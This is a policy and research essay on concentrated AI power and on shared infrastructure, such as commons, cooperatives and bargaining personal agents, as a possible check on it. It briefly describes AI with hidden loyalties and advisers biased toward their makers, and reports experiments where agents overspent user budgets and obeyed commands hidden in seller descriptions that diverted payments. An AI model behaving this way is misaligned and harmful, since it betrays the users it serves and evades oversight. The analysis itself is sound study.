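# Privately Governed Shared Infrastructure as a Check on Concentrated AI Power

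## What concentrated AI power is and how shared infrastructure could limit it

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence, and a few, some of them the same, own most of the computers it runs on. The usual remedies for this kind of private power are competition law, regulation and public ownership, which all work through the state. Other proposals rely on computers, data, models, software or rules that many independent parties use and none owns alone. Members would run this shared infrastructure through private governance, meaning rules they make and enforce themselves by contract or association, much as the members of a credit union run a bank. Whether such institutions can limit power over AI depends partly on the kind of power.

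### Three kinds of concentration

In this report, concentration of AI power means control of advanced AI, and of what it can do, by so few people that others cannot effectively resist or replace them. Some writers use the phrase more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. A country could correct unequal sharing with taxes if its government could still tax the people who own the AI. The narrower definition concerns whether the government would still have that power.

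Discussions of concentrated AI power often treat three different situations as one: only a few firms sell AI, only a few organisations can build a frontier model (one at or near the highest existing capability), and a few people can act without political restraint.

The evidence on the number of sellers conflicts. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, with no provider holding a fifth of the market. But the data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and Chinese open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can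 download) drew about two thirds of its traffic. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Even if those three had split their 88% equally, the index would be at least 2,580. Revenue data also suggest higher concentration. According to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI. Akimitsu presents the OpenRouter figure as a proxy, but it is probably a poor one for paying business customers.

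Building frontier models depends heavily on compute, the chips and running time needed for training and use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates, which have wide margins of error, were about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest served smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems. That remainder could shrink fast. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the total and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would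 double their share in two and a half years.

Neither count settles the political question of whether those who hold power obey the courts, because a president who buys from a dozen competing suppliers may still ignore court rulings, while a monopolist may follow them.

### From control of AI to political power

The fullest introduction to the political danger is *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Its extreme case is a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar argues that large undertakings have always needed many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Someone who commands a large workforce of AI systems needs far fewer willing humans, and whoever has the best systems gains the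 most. Hadshar then describes three ways this could lead to political control.

An AI-enabled power grab is one way power could become concentrated. Armed forces might train military AI to obey an official rather than the law, a developer might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or an attacker might hack many military systems at once. A conventional coup needs soldiers to take part or stand aside, but an automated one might not. Hadshar adds that a few people who seized one government would still be far from controlling everything, since no single institution has that much power today.

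Economic forces could produce a similar result without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken even where elections continued. In a more extreme version, a company or country with a lasting monopoly on the best AI would grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. Hadshar calls the economic routes speculative, and the extreme version would be hard to achieve because the leader would need to start with more than half of world output and keep its technology from spreading.

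Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. It could result from secrecy, speed, AI advisers biased towards the companies that made them, or persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes. Each route also makes the others easier, because wealth buys influence, which then protects that wealth, and a confused public is less able to resist either.

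All this is reasoning about mechanisms, illustrated with scenarios, and the profile gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may not speed up AI research much, which would let laggards catch up. Competition may also keep strong models spread among many developers and users, and existing institutions may respond in time. The profile also cautions that closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Shared infrastructure run by an institution independent of both would avoid this tradeoff if it worked.

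### The layers of AI production

Control differs at each stage between the factory and the user. At the chip layer, only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the packaging that joins processor to memory. Nvidia sells roughly 70% of finished AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), though Akimitsu puts the largest supplier's share at 86%.

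The compute layer consists of data centres full of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses some 13,000 public documents to map the industry and finds that data is its least concentrated layer. Data suppliers can still lose their independence. In June 2025, for example, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which had prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

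At the model layer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest systems private, while many Chinese developers, whose models are some months behind, publish theirs. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, requires both the parameters and the chips. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run an open-weight model, but only the developer or a large cloud company that hosts it can run a closed one.

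Many firms make applications and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), and most of these firms build on someone else's model. IBM, for example, has put OpenAI's models inside the platform its consultants use.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from the user towards the physical inputs. Cloud services score 1,410 on the index, high-speed memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and the printing machines 10,000, the maximum. Cen and colleagues agree that hardware is the most concentrated layer but put models close behind it. On a scale from 0 (all companies are equal) to 1 (one company has everything), they give compute and hardware 0.88, models 0.87 and data 0.76. The two studies differ on models because Cen and colleagues counted reported dealings between organisations, whatever the sums involved, and began their search from 36 model developers. Their measure therefore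 reflects how central a company is rather than how much it sells. Activity in their data appears to have grown more concentrated since the end of 2023, even though the number of organisations has risen.

### Open access and governed commons

Two questions separate the ways of running any of these layers: who decides, and whom can they keep out?

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom they can exclude | Example in AI |
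|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Owners and the managers they appoint | Anyone who does not pay or breaks the firm's terms | A closed model that its developer sells online |
| State body | Officials acting under law | Anyone the law does not entitle | A publicly funded research supercomputer |
| Open access | Nobody; each user acts alone | No one | Model parameters that anyone may download and use |
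| Governed commons | Members, under rules they can change | Outsiders, and members who break the rules | A data cooperative |

People often confuse the last two. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives everyone access to that model, but it alone still decides whether to publish the next one.

The best-known argument against shared resources rests on the same confusion. Suppose ten families graze cattle on one meadow. An extra cow earns its owner 100 a year but does 200 of damage to the grass, and the ten families share that loss equally. The owner gains 100 and loses only 20, so the owner buys the cow. When every family does the same, each gains 100 and loses 200. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968 and concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent it.

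But the meadow in the story has no rules and no way to keep outsiders off. If the families agree on a quota, with a fine of 90 for exceeding it, an extra cow leaves its owner 10 worse off. The fine works only if the families can also exclude strangers, since otherwise a family that holds back leaves grass for a newcomer who never agreed to the quota. The families still share the meadow under this agreement, so the ruin comes from open access rather than from sharing.

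Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, found many real communities that had made such agreements, and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for the work. Irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries under rules their own users wrote. In the prize lecture, Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, cited large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world against the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do. Ostrom also compared the institutions that endured with those that failed and drew out eight features of the lasting ones. On the meadow they would look like this:

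1. Everyone knows where the meadow ends and which families may use it.
2. The quota suits the local grass, and families that graze more also do more of the fencing.
3. The families who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Whoever counts the cattle is a member or answers to the members.
5. A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious ones bring larger penalties.
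6. Families can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government accepts their right to make these rules.
8. If the meadow belongs to a larger system, such as a whole valley, small groups handle local matters and join in larger bodies for the rest.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the eight principles to every layer of AI production and calls this a wager, which seems right. Compute is like grass on a shared pasture in that one user's hour on a chip is unavailable to anyone else, though access to compute is far easier to restrict. Model parameters are different because copying them uses nothing up, but the work of hosting, documentation, data cleaning and licence defence that supports them can still run short. A shared model is therefore more likely to fail from too little contribution to its upkeep than from overuse, so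 the principles that tie use to contribution matter more than those that ration use.

Ostrom's principles concern what helps a commons last. But a well-run irrigation society can flourish for generations beside a landlord who owns the rest of the valley, so a shared AI institution's survival would not by itself show that it had limited anyone else's power.

### Legal forms

A group that wants to own computers or sign contracts needs a legal body, and the type it chooses determines who votes. In a cooperative, the users, workers or suppliers own the enterprise, usually with one vote each, and any surplus goes back to them or into the business. A foundation has no owners, and a board runs it for a purpose fixed in its charter. This structure protects it from sale but may leave users without a vote. Companies that want a common standard or facility often form an industry consortium, where members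 that pay higher fees may have more influence. In a trust, a trustee holds property or rights, such as rights over patients' data, and has a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries, who need not manage anything themselves.

Token-governed networks are the newest form. Their members vote with digital tokens, and software carries out many of the decisions. Voting power is commonly proportional to the number of tokens a member holds, so people can often buy votes by buying tokens.

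None of these forms is a governed commons by itself. A consortium of the five largest cloud companies, for example, would privately govern shared infrastructure, but the people most affected by its decisions would have no say in them.

### Four ways to check power

A shared institution could limit a dominant company in four ways: by giving users an alternative, by putting competitive pressure on prices and terms, by bargaining for its members, and by removing any single owner's power to cut off everyone's access. These help most directly when a market has few sellers. They address the shortage of companies building strong models only if the institution can train such models itself, rather than just serve other people's. Their effect on political power is less direct. 80,000 Hours worries that if one company were far ahead, outsiders might lack AI good enough to detect secret loyalties in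 its systems. Capable models under separate control would help outsiders detect them, and AI advisers accountable to their users would make epistemic interference harder. But a cooperative will not stop an automated army controlled by one official.

The simplest check on a dominant AI firm is its customers' ability to leave. They need a substitute good enough for their work and a way to take their data and tools with them. If shared infrastructure provided both, a measurable share of customers would move within months after the firm raised its prices or worsened its terms, and they would continue their work at similar quality. Membership figures are much weaker evidence of success, because members may keep using the dominant firm for all their difficult work.

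A member-owned seller may also help people who never join it, because private rivals must come close to its prices and terms or lose business. This pressure is known as the yardstick effect. Researchers could test for it by checking whether private firms offer non-members better terms in markets with a member-owned seller than in similar markets without one. Falling prices alone would not be enough evidence, since AI prices can fall for many other reasons.

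Collective bargaining suits people when a company wants what they supply but can do without any one contribution, such as a single writer's books or a single hospital's records. According to *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), information without collective bargaining ends up either under one party's private control or public, and making it public also creates openings for concentration. A group that can withhold its members' information has a third option, releasing it on common terms. The group succeeds if it wins a payment, a right of audit or a limit on use that the company had refused to members individually, and the company then keeps to the agreement.

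Protection against a cut-off matters most for inputs that are cheap and irreplaceable. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, is a negligible part of their cost, so its price hardly matters, but manufacturers cannot make those chips without it. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A shared data centre would not protect its members against such export controls. It could protect them against being cut off by a single cloud company or developer, provided that several independent owners held the machines, the model parameters and the authority to run them. Members could test this by removing the largest contributor, in a drill or a real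 dispute, and seeing whether the service continues. A network of fifty owners who all rent their machines from the same cloud company would fail this test.

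## The case for personal agents that bargain under shared voluntary rules

A member-owned data centre gives people another supplier. A different proposal would strengthen their position with whatever suppliers exist by giving each person a personal agent, an AI system that searches, negotiates and acts for them. The agents would make agreements with one another under rules their users had chosen to accept. The shared infrastructure would mostly be these rules and the software that applies them.

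Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the idea most fully. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, makes a related case. Both build on an old argument about why people fail to make agreements that would benefit them.

### Coase's argument

Governments usually deal with pollution by law. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a polluter and its neighbours could also make a deal, in which the side that cared more paid the other to give way. Such deals are often blocked by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, reaching an agreement and enforcing it. In its usual textbook form, the Coase theorem says that if these costs are zero and property rights are clear, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome (one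 that no further deal could improve for everyone), whoever held the rights at the start. Medema (2020) reviewed the literature and found that economists disagree about what the theorem assumes and claims.

Suppose a factory earns $60,000 from a process whose smoke does $10 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $100,000 in total. Together, the factory and the residents would be $40,000 better off without the smoke. If the law allows the smoke, the residents could offer the factory $80,000 to stop. Each resident would pay $8 and come out $2 ahead, and the factory would gain $20,000. But someone has to find every resident, explain the offer and collect the money, and the deal is only worthwhile if this costs less than $4 per resident. At $15 each it would cost $150,000, so the smoke continues, but at five cents each it would cost $500 and the deal goes through.

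If the law instead gave the residents a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $100,000 for permission to pollute, which is worth only $60,000 to it, so it would not ask. The air therefore ends up clean under either law, as long as bargaining is easy. Otherwise the law alone decides the outcome, which gives everyone a reason to fight over who writes it.

### How cheap agreements could disperse power

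Krier argues that societies hand decisions to central authorities largely because of costs like the $15. The authority cannot know each person's circumstances, so it writes blunt rules, such as a traffic ban that would treat trivial and dangerous nuisances alike. Personal agents could take those circumstances into account when they negotiate. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent quotes a high price for diesel fumes, the truck's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour, and the truck either pays or goes another way. A neighbour in labour gets through free because the other residents' agents drop their prices.

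Making agreements cheaper to negotiate could also help large, unorganised groups. A developer or a large polluter can afford lawyers and lobbyists, but ten thousand people who each stand to lose $10 usually cannot, because none of them would sensibly spend more than $10. Krier suggests that their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for the whole group, like a union that lasts only as long as the dispute. This is the strongest reason to think the scheme could limit concentrated power. Agents might also make it harder for suppliers to keep customers, since an agent could compare fifty suppliers and move an account overnight.

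The Foresight Institute adds a way to make promises believable. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to share their work. Alice's agent runs a program that releases her part when Bob's arrives, Bob's agent runs the matching program, and each side can read the other's code beforehand. Neither has to trust the other or hire a lawyer. In *Skim the Manual*, another chapter of the same book, Duettmann (2025) argues that a single dominant actor can break agreements without consequence, whereas many actors of similar size can join forces against anyone who does. Duettmann's model is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which named guarantor powers that any injured party could call on. All of this assumes that knowledge stays with individuals and their agents, an assumption that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig dispute.

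### The parts that people would share

The residents need more than capable agents to make the factory deal at five cents a head. They need a directory where their agents can find one another and the factory's. They need proof that each agent represents one real resident, since the factory could otherwise fill the coalition with agents for invented residents. They need an escrow service to hold each $8 payment until a sensor confirms that the smoke has stopped, and an arbitrator to decide whether a single smoky day counts as a breach. They also need a bargaining club that pools their agents and turns 10,000 private views into a single offer.

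Residents who cannot pay for an agent also need one. Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists fund baseline agents, much as many countries provide public defenders. They could issue vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, or give everyone an allowance of compute to use as they like. He would generously subsidise legal representation, healthcare choices and democratic decisions, but would not subsidise disputes over garage parking.

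Companies have begun to build some of these parts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a payment protocol that Google developed with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, in which cryptographically signed mandates cover what an agent may spend. Common protocols make it easier to change supplier, but any part that one participant controls becomes a new bottleneck. For example, a company that ran the only directory could decide whose agents anyone finds, much as a dominant search engine can decide which websites people see.

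### Private information

Agents make it easy to exchange messages, but the messages may still be false. A seller who would accept $40 has a reason to ask for more, and the buyer's agent cannot check the seller's real minimum.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how stubborn this problem is. They considered one seller, one buyer and one object, where each trader knows only their own valuation and the ranges of possible valuations overlap. No set of rules can then do all of the following:

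- make honesty each trader's best policy, provided the other is honest
- leave neither trader expecting to lose by taking part
- work without money from outside
- produce a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does

A trader stops misrepresenting the truth only when it cannot gain by doing so, which on average means receiving the whole gain from the trade. Two traders cannot both receive the whole gain unless someone else pays for one of them.

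Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best available rules, both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. Each trader still shades the price in their own favor. A seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a trade that would have created $20 of value. They trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. This misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of their total value, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Completing all of them would take a subsidy of $16.67 for every pair that bargains.

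A loss of 16% might be tolerable, and the theorem has exceptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) show that two people can trade efficiently under different assumptions about how they value money, provided their preferences do not depend too strongly on what they privately know. More usefully for this proposal, they cite a long line of results in which trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Personal agents should therefore do well when someone wants a used bicycle and twenty people are selling one, because competition limits how much any seller can exaggerate.

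### Agreements that need everyone

Pollution is harder because the residents do not compete with one another. If each has a right to clean air, the factory needs every resident's consent.

A deal to pollute would be worth making if the factory instead gained $150,000 and the harm to its 10,000 residents were spread evenly from $0 to $20 each, for a total of about $100,000. That would leave roughly $50,000 to share. But a resident who would suffer $3 of harm can claim $20, and among so many people, this one exaggeration is very unlikely to prevent the deal. To be sure of everyone's consent, the factory must pay each resident the maximum of $20. The total would be $200,000, which is more than the factory would gain, so it gives up.

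Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree, and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability that a group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the change is efficient. Faster messages do not help, because the obstacle is each person's incentive to exaggerate.

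Dropping unanimity causes a different problem, which Dixit and Olson identified in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). In a voluntary agreement, people first decide whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. In the original example, the law allows the smoke and the residents must raise at least $60,000 to stop it. If 7,000 residents join, any one of them can leave, pay nothing and still breathe the cleaner air. Members have a reason to keep leaving until 6,000 remain and the deal needs every one of them. Each is then paying $10 for $10 worth of clean air, so a joining cost of five cents, the same five cents that seemed to save the deal, is enough to stop all of them from joining. Outcomes in Dixit and Olson's model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one.

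The transparent agents that the Foresight Institute describes might help here. The residents' agents could all run code that pays the factory only if at least 9,900 people join, and everyone could check that nobody is able to change the code. If exactly 9,900 joined, each would pay about $6 for $10 worth of clean air, and would lose by leaving because the deal would then be canceled. People can rarely make a credible threat to cancel, because everyone knows that a group of 9,800 would be foolish to abandon a good deal, but software could carry out the threat. However, the high threshold brings back the problem of private information. If 200 residents do not mind the smoke, or never answer their agents' questions, the group misses its target and the smoke continues.

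Excluding people who do not pay only partly solves the free-rider problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) studied club goods, which many people can share but which the owners can close to outsiders. A member-owned data centre is roughly such a good. The paper gives examples in which bargaining fails even without transaction costs, because some people do better by staying out while others build the facility and then negotiating access.

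Bargaining can also fail because of costs that people incur before it begins. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) considers parties who must spend something in advance, for example to work out what they want. Once someone has spent the money, the other side has no reason to take it into account, so a person who expects a small share of the gain may never prepare. The two sides could negotiate over who pays for the preparation, but that negotiation needs preparation too. Agents would greatly reduce these costs but not remove them, since users would still have to think about their preferences and explain them.

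### Whether the bargaining club rewards honesty

Krier anticipates the holdout problem and offers the bargaining club as an answer. If a developer wants to build in a residential neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that gives every homeowner the same price. Krier claims that honesty is then the best strategy, because overstating the minimum puts the deal at risk without raising the owner's payment.

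The claim fails for the owner with the highest minimum, which sets the price. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three owners, who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and is willing to pay a total of up to $200,000. A common price that satisfies everyone must be at least $60,000, so the club asks for $180,000 and the developer agrees. If the third owner had entered $65,000, the club would have asked for $195,000, the developer would still have agreed, and that owner would have gained $5,000. Had the exaggeration ended the deal, the third owner would have lost nothing, because a deal at exactly $60,000 would leave that owner no better off than no deal. Since the owners do not know who has the highest minimum, each has some reason to exaggerate.

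A common price also blocks good deals. A developer willing to pay $100,000 will reject the club's price of $180,000, even though the three owners needed only $90,000 in total. The club could instead pay each owner the figure that owner entered, but then owners would receive more by overstating their figures, as long as the deal still goes through.

The club could reward honesty if the developer needed only two of three similar plots. It would sell the two with the lowest entries and pay both owners the third owner's figure, so an owner's entry would decide whether that owner sold but not the price they received. This works because the owners are competing to sell. But Krier's neighbourhood has to consent as a whole, so Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies there.

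### Fees and fading votes

Krier suggests stronger remedies for owners who name absurd prices. An owner might pay a regular fee set as a percentage of the price they claim. At 1%, an owner who blocks a project by claiming $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. The votes of owners who repeatedly bid too high might count for less. A coalition that vetoes a project might have to reimburse the wider public for the resulting higher rents and longer commutes.

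These measures would probably discourage bluffing, but it is doubtful that they are voluntary. Someone who buys a house knowing the club's rules has agreed to them, as buyers in many managed housing developments do now, but existing residents have not, and a determined bluffer will refuse to join. The fee therefore works only if somebody can charge it to non-members, which makes it a tax. Fading votes have a similar effect, because an owner whose vote has faded far enough must accept what the others decide. The fee also falls on honest people, so an elderly owner who truly would not leave for $10 million pays the same $100,000 as a bluffer. Dixit and Olson also use a kind of coercion to restore efficiency in their model.

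A scheme can impose penalties and still count as private governance. The lasting commons that Ostrom studied also fined people. The test is whether people had a real chance to decline the rules, and most residents would not have that chance if they could escape the rules only by moving house.

### Starting rights and wealth

Every bargain starts from a legal default, and Krier concedes that agents cannot supply it. In the factory example, the air ends up clean under either law, but the residents are between $6 and $10 poorer each if they have to buy clean air. The default can also determine whether the air is clean. If the residents can spare only $5 each, however much the smoke harms them, they raise $50,000 and the factory keeps polluting. If the same residents have a right to clean air, the factory stops because it cannot afford the $100,000 it would owe them. Krier gives the example of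 a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash.

Krier regards the starting rights as a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He would settle commercial matters, such as delivery routes, by willingness to pay, and give everyone an equal vote on community values. Someone then has to decide which issues belong in which group, and the essay's own examples show that this is hard. It lists a neighbourhood's character among the matters for an equal vote, but soon afterwards describes a developer buying it from homeowners.

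### What the state must still do

Krier's proposal still depends on the state. If a truck's agent agrees to a clean-air fee and the trucking company refuses to pay, a court must be able to force it to. He also accepts that no payment could justify releasing a pathogen, so the state must forbid catastrophic acts outright.

Krier also concedes the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot bind themselves by contract, because nobody stands above them to enforce it. He replies that open records of bargains would make expropriation politically riskier, and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures might restrain an official who fears exposure, but not one who controls the army. The Foresight Institute likewise accepts that voluntary rules hold while each participant is small compared with everyone else, because each then needs the others to keep the rules, and that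 they may collapse if one participant grows to nearly the size of the rest combined. The scheme might help keep power dispersed, but it offers little protection against a company or government that no longer needs anyone's agreement.

Large firms may also decline to negotiate. One reader who commented on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, which published it, argued that suppliers often have no interest in spending compute on bargaining with consumers, even if they might lose a coalition of them to a competitor. If a company makes only take-it-or-leave-it offers, an agent is mainly useful for finding another supplier, if one exists. Another reader observed that effort and expense are sometimes useful because they show that a person is serious. AI has made it trivial to send out tailored job applications, so employers now learn less from each one.

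### How well agents shop

Experiments show that agents can already do much of the work the scheme requires. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents shopped for customers and sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase was worth nothing unless it included all of them. When the researchers gave the shopping agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the leading models still beat a shopper who picked the cheapest business with the right items.

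When the agents received a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses. They tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third offer rarely or never, so a business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by offering better prices.

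These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently. Either way, a shared rule could help by having the market hold all offers until a deadline and release them together, so that no business gains by answering first. The leading models in the experiment had little preference for any position in a list of search results, which suggests that they would treat offers released together fairly evenly. A good argument for shared rules in general is that one rule protects every customer, including those with poor agents.

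### Whether weaker agents get worse deals

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated. To measure what a weaker agent costs its user, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the 39 negotiations that ended in a sale under every pairing. The table gives results for two of the three weaker models.

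| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The sellers' 14% loss is a share of revenue, so a seller whose costs were 80% of the price would lose about 70% of the profit. In ordinary shopping the individual is the buyer and loses perhaps 2%. But people are sellers when they offer their labour, their data or an old car, and a weak agent could then be expensive.

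Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget 12% of the time and GPT-3.5 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o mini. Many buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked for it, and some then paid more than the list price. In the Microsoft market, weaker models could be hijacked. Bansal and colleagues had businesses hide commands in their descriptions, and these commands often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

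Both experiments used artificial customers, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used 69 of the company's employees, who had real belongings to sell and $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and agents then traded for them without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know about this difference. In the one copy whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

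Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user about 12% or 13% whether selling or buying. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that if Opus agents also found better opportunities, the price gaps overstate the effect. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so users probably could not have made up for a weaker model that way.

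### Whether people notice

Participants in *Project Deal* rated deals by either model as almost equally fair, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale of 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a modest real preference, so the evidence that people did not notice the difference is weaker than the evidence that they lost money. However, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. Ordinary customers would not get that comparison, so they would probably notice even less.

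None of these experiments set a real person's agent against a real company. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes closer in subject matter, since most of its scenarios put a personal agent against an institution over matters such as insurance claims, medical bills and rent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines a different weakness, the gap between agent and user. In one of its games, players divide $100, and the study compares agents that know their user's payoffs with agents that must ask the user for guidance. Many people may hesitate to delegate at all. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), 1,688 participants rated their willingness to let AI handle future negotiations at an average of 4.1 on a six-point scale.

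In a price negotiation, an agent's advantage depends on how it compares with the other side's agent, so a cheap agent that improves every year can keep losing to an expensive one that improves just as fast. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes the shift from contests between people to contests between their agents as a new source of inequality. Krier expects inequality between agents to fade as the technology gets cheaper, and remarks that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but phones do not bargain against each other. A baseline agent would guarantee every tenant some representation without guaranteeing a good result against the landlord's agent.

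*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That might work for two people trading a bicycle, but few tenants can choose a landlord based on how capable the landlord's agent is. The paper also argues that even unequal agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. This is plausible because most people now deal with those platforms without an agent.

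Competition is supposed to keep the agents loyal. Krier expects users to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them, since changing provider will cost almost nothing. *Project Deal* casts doubt on whether users could identify them quickly. Anthropic had to run four parallel markets and pool 782 transactions to detect a difference of about $2.50 an item, whereas a customer sees only their own purchases, each made once. An association that pooled its members' deals could compare agents and publish which ones get the best terms. It would need its members' records and enough independence from the companies that supply the agents.

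## The case for member-owned AI services and governed commons

An association that compares agents would help its members choose between suppliers, but the suppliers would still decide what to offer. Supporters of cooperatives think users should own the AI service itself. They argue that whoever owns a service decides what it charges, what it records and how hard it is to leave, so bargaining and regulation address the resulting problems but not their cause.

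### Ownership as the source of the problem

Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, describes how a few companies came to own so much of the industry. A large platform collects data from its users and uses it to improve its service, which attracts more users. The profits pay for scarce researchers and for data centres that smaller rivals cannot afford. The big companies recruit these researchers mostly by buying start-ups, and Apple alone made 29 such purchases between 2010 and 2021. Once a company dominates its market, it restricts access to its data and makes switching harder. Verdegem calls this last step enclosure, after the fencing of common land.

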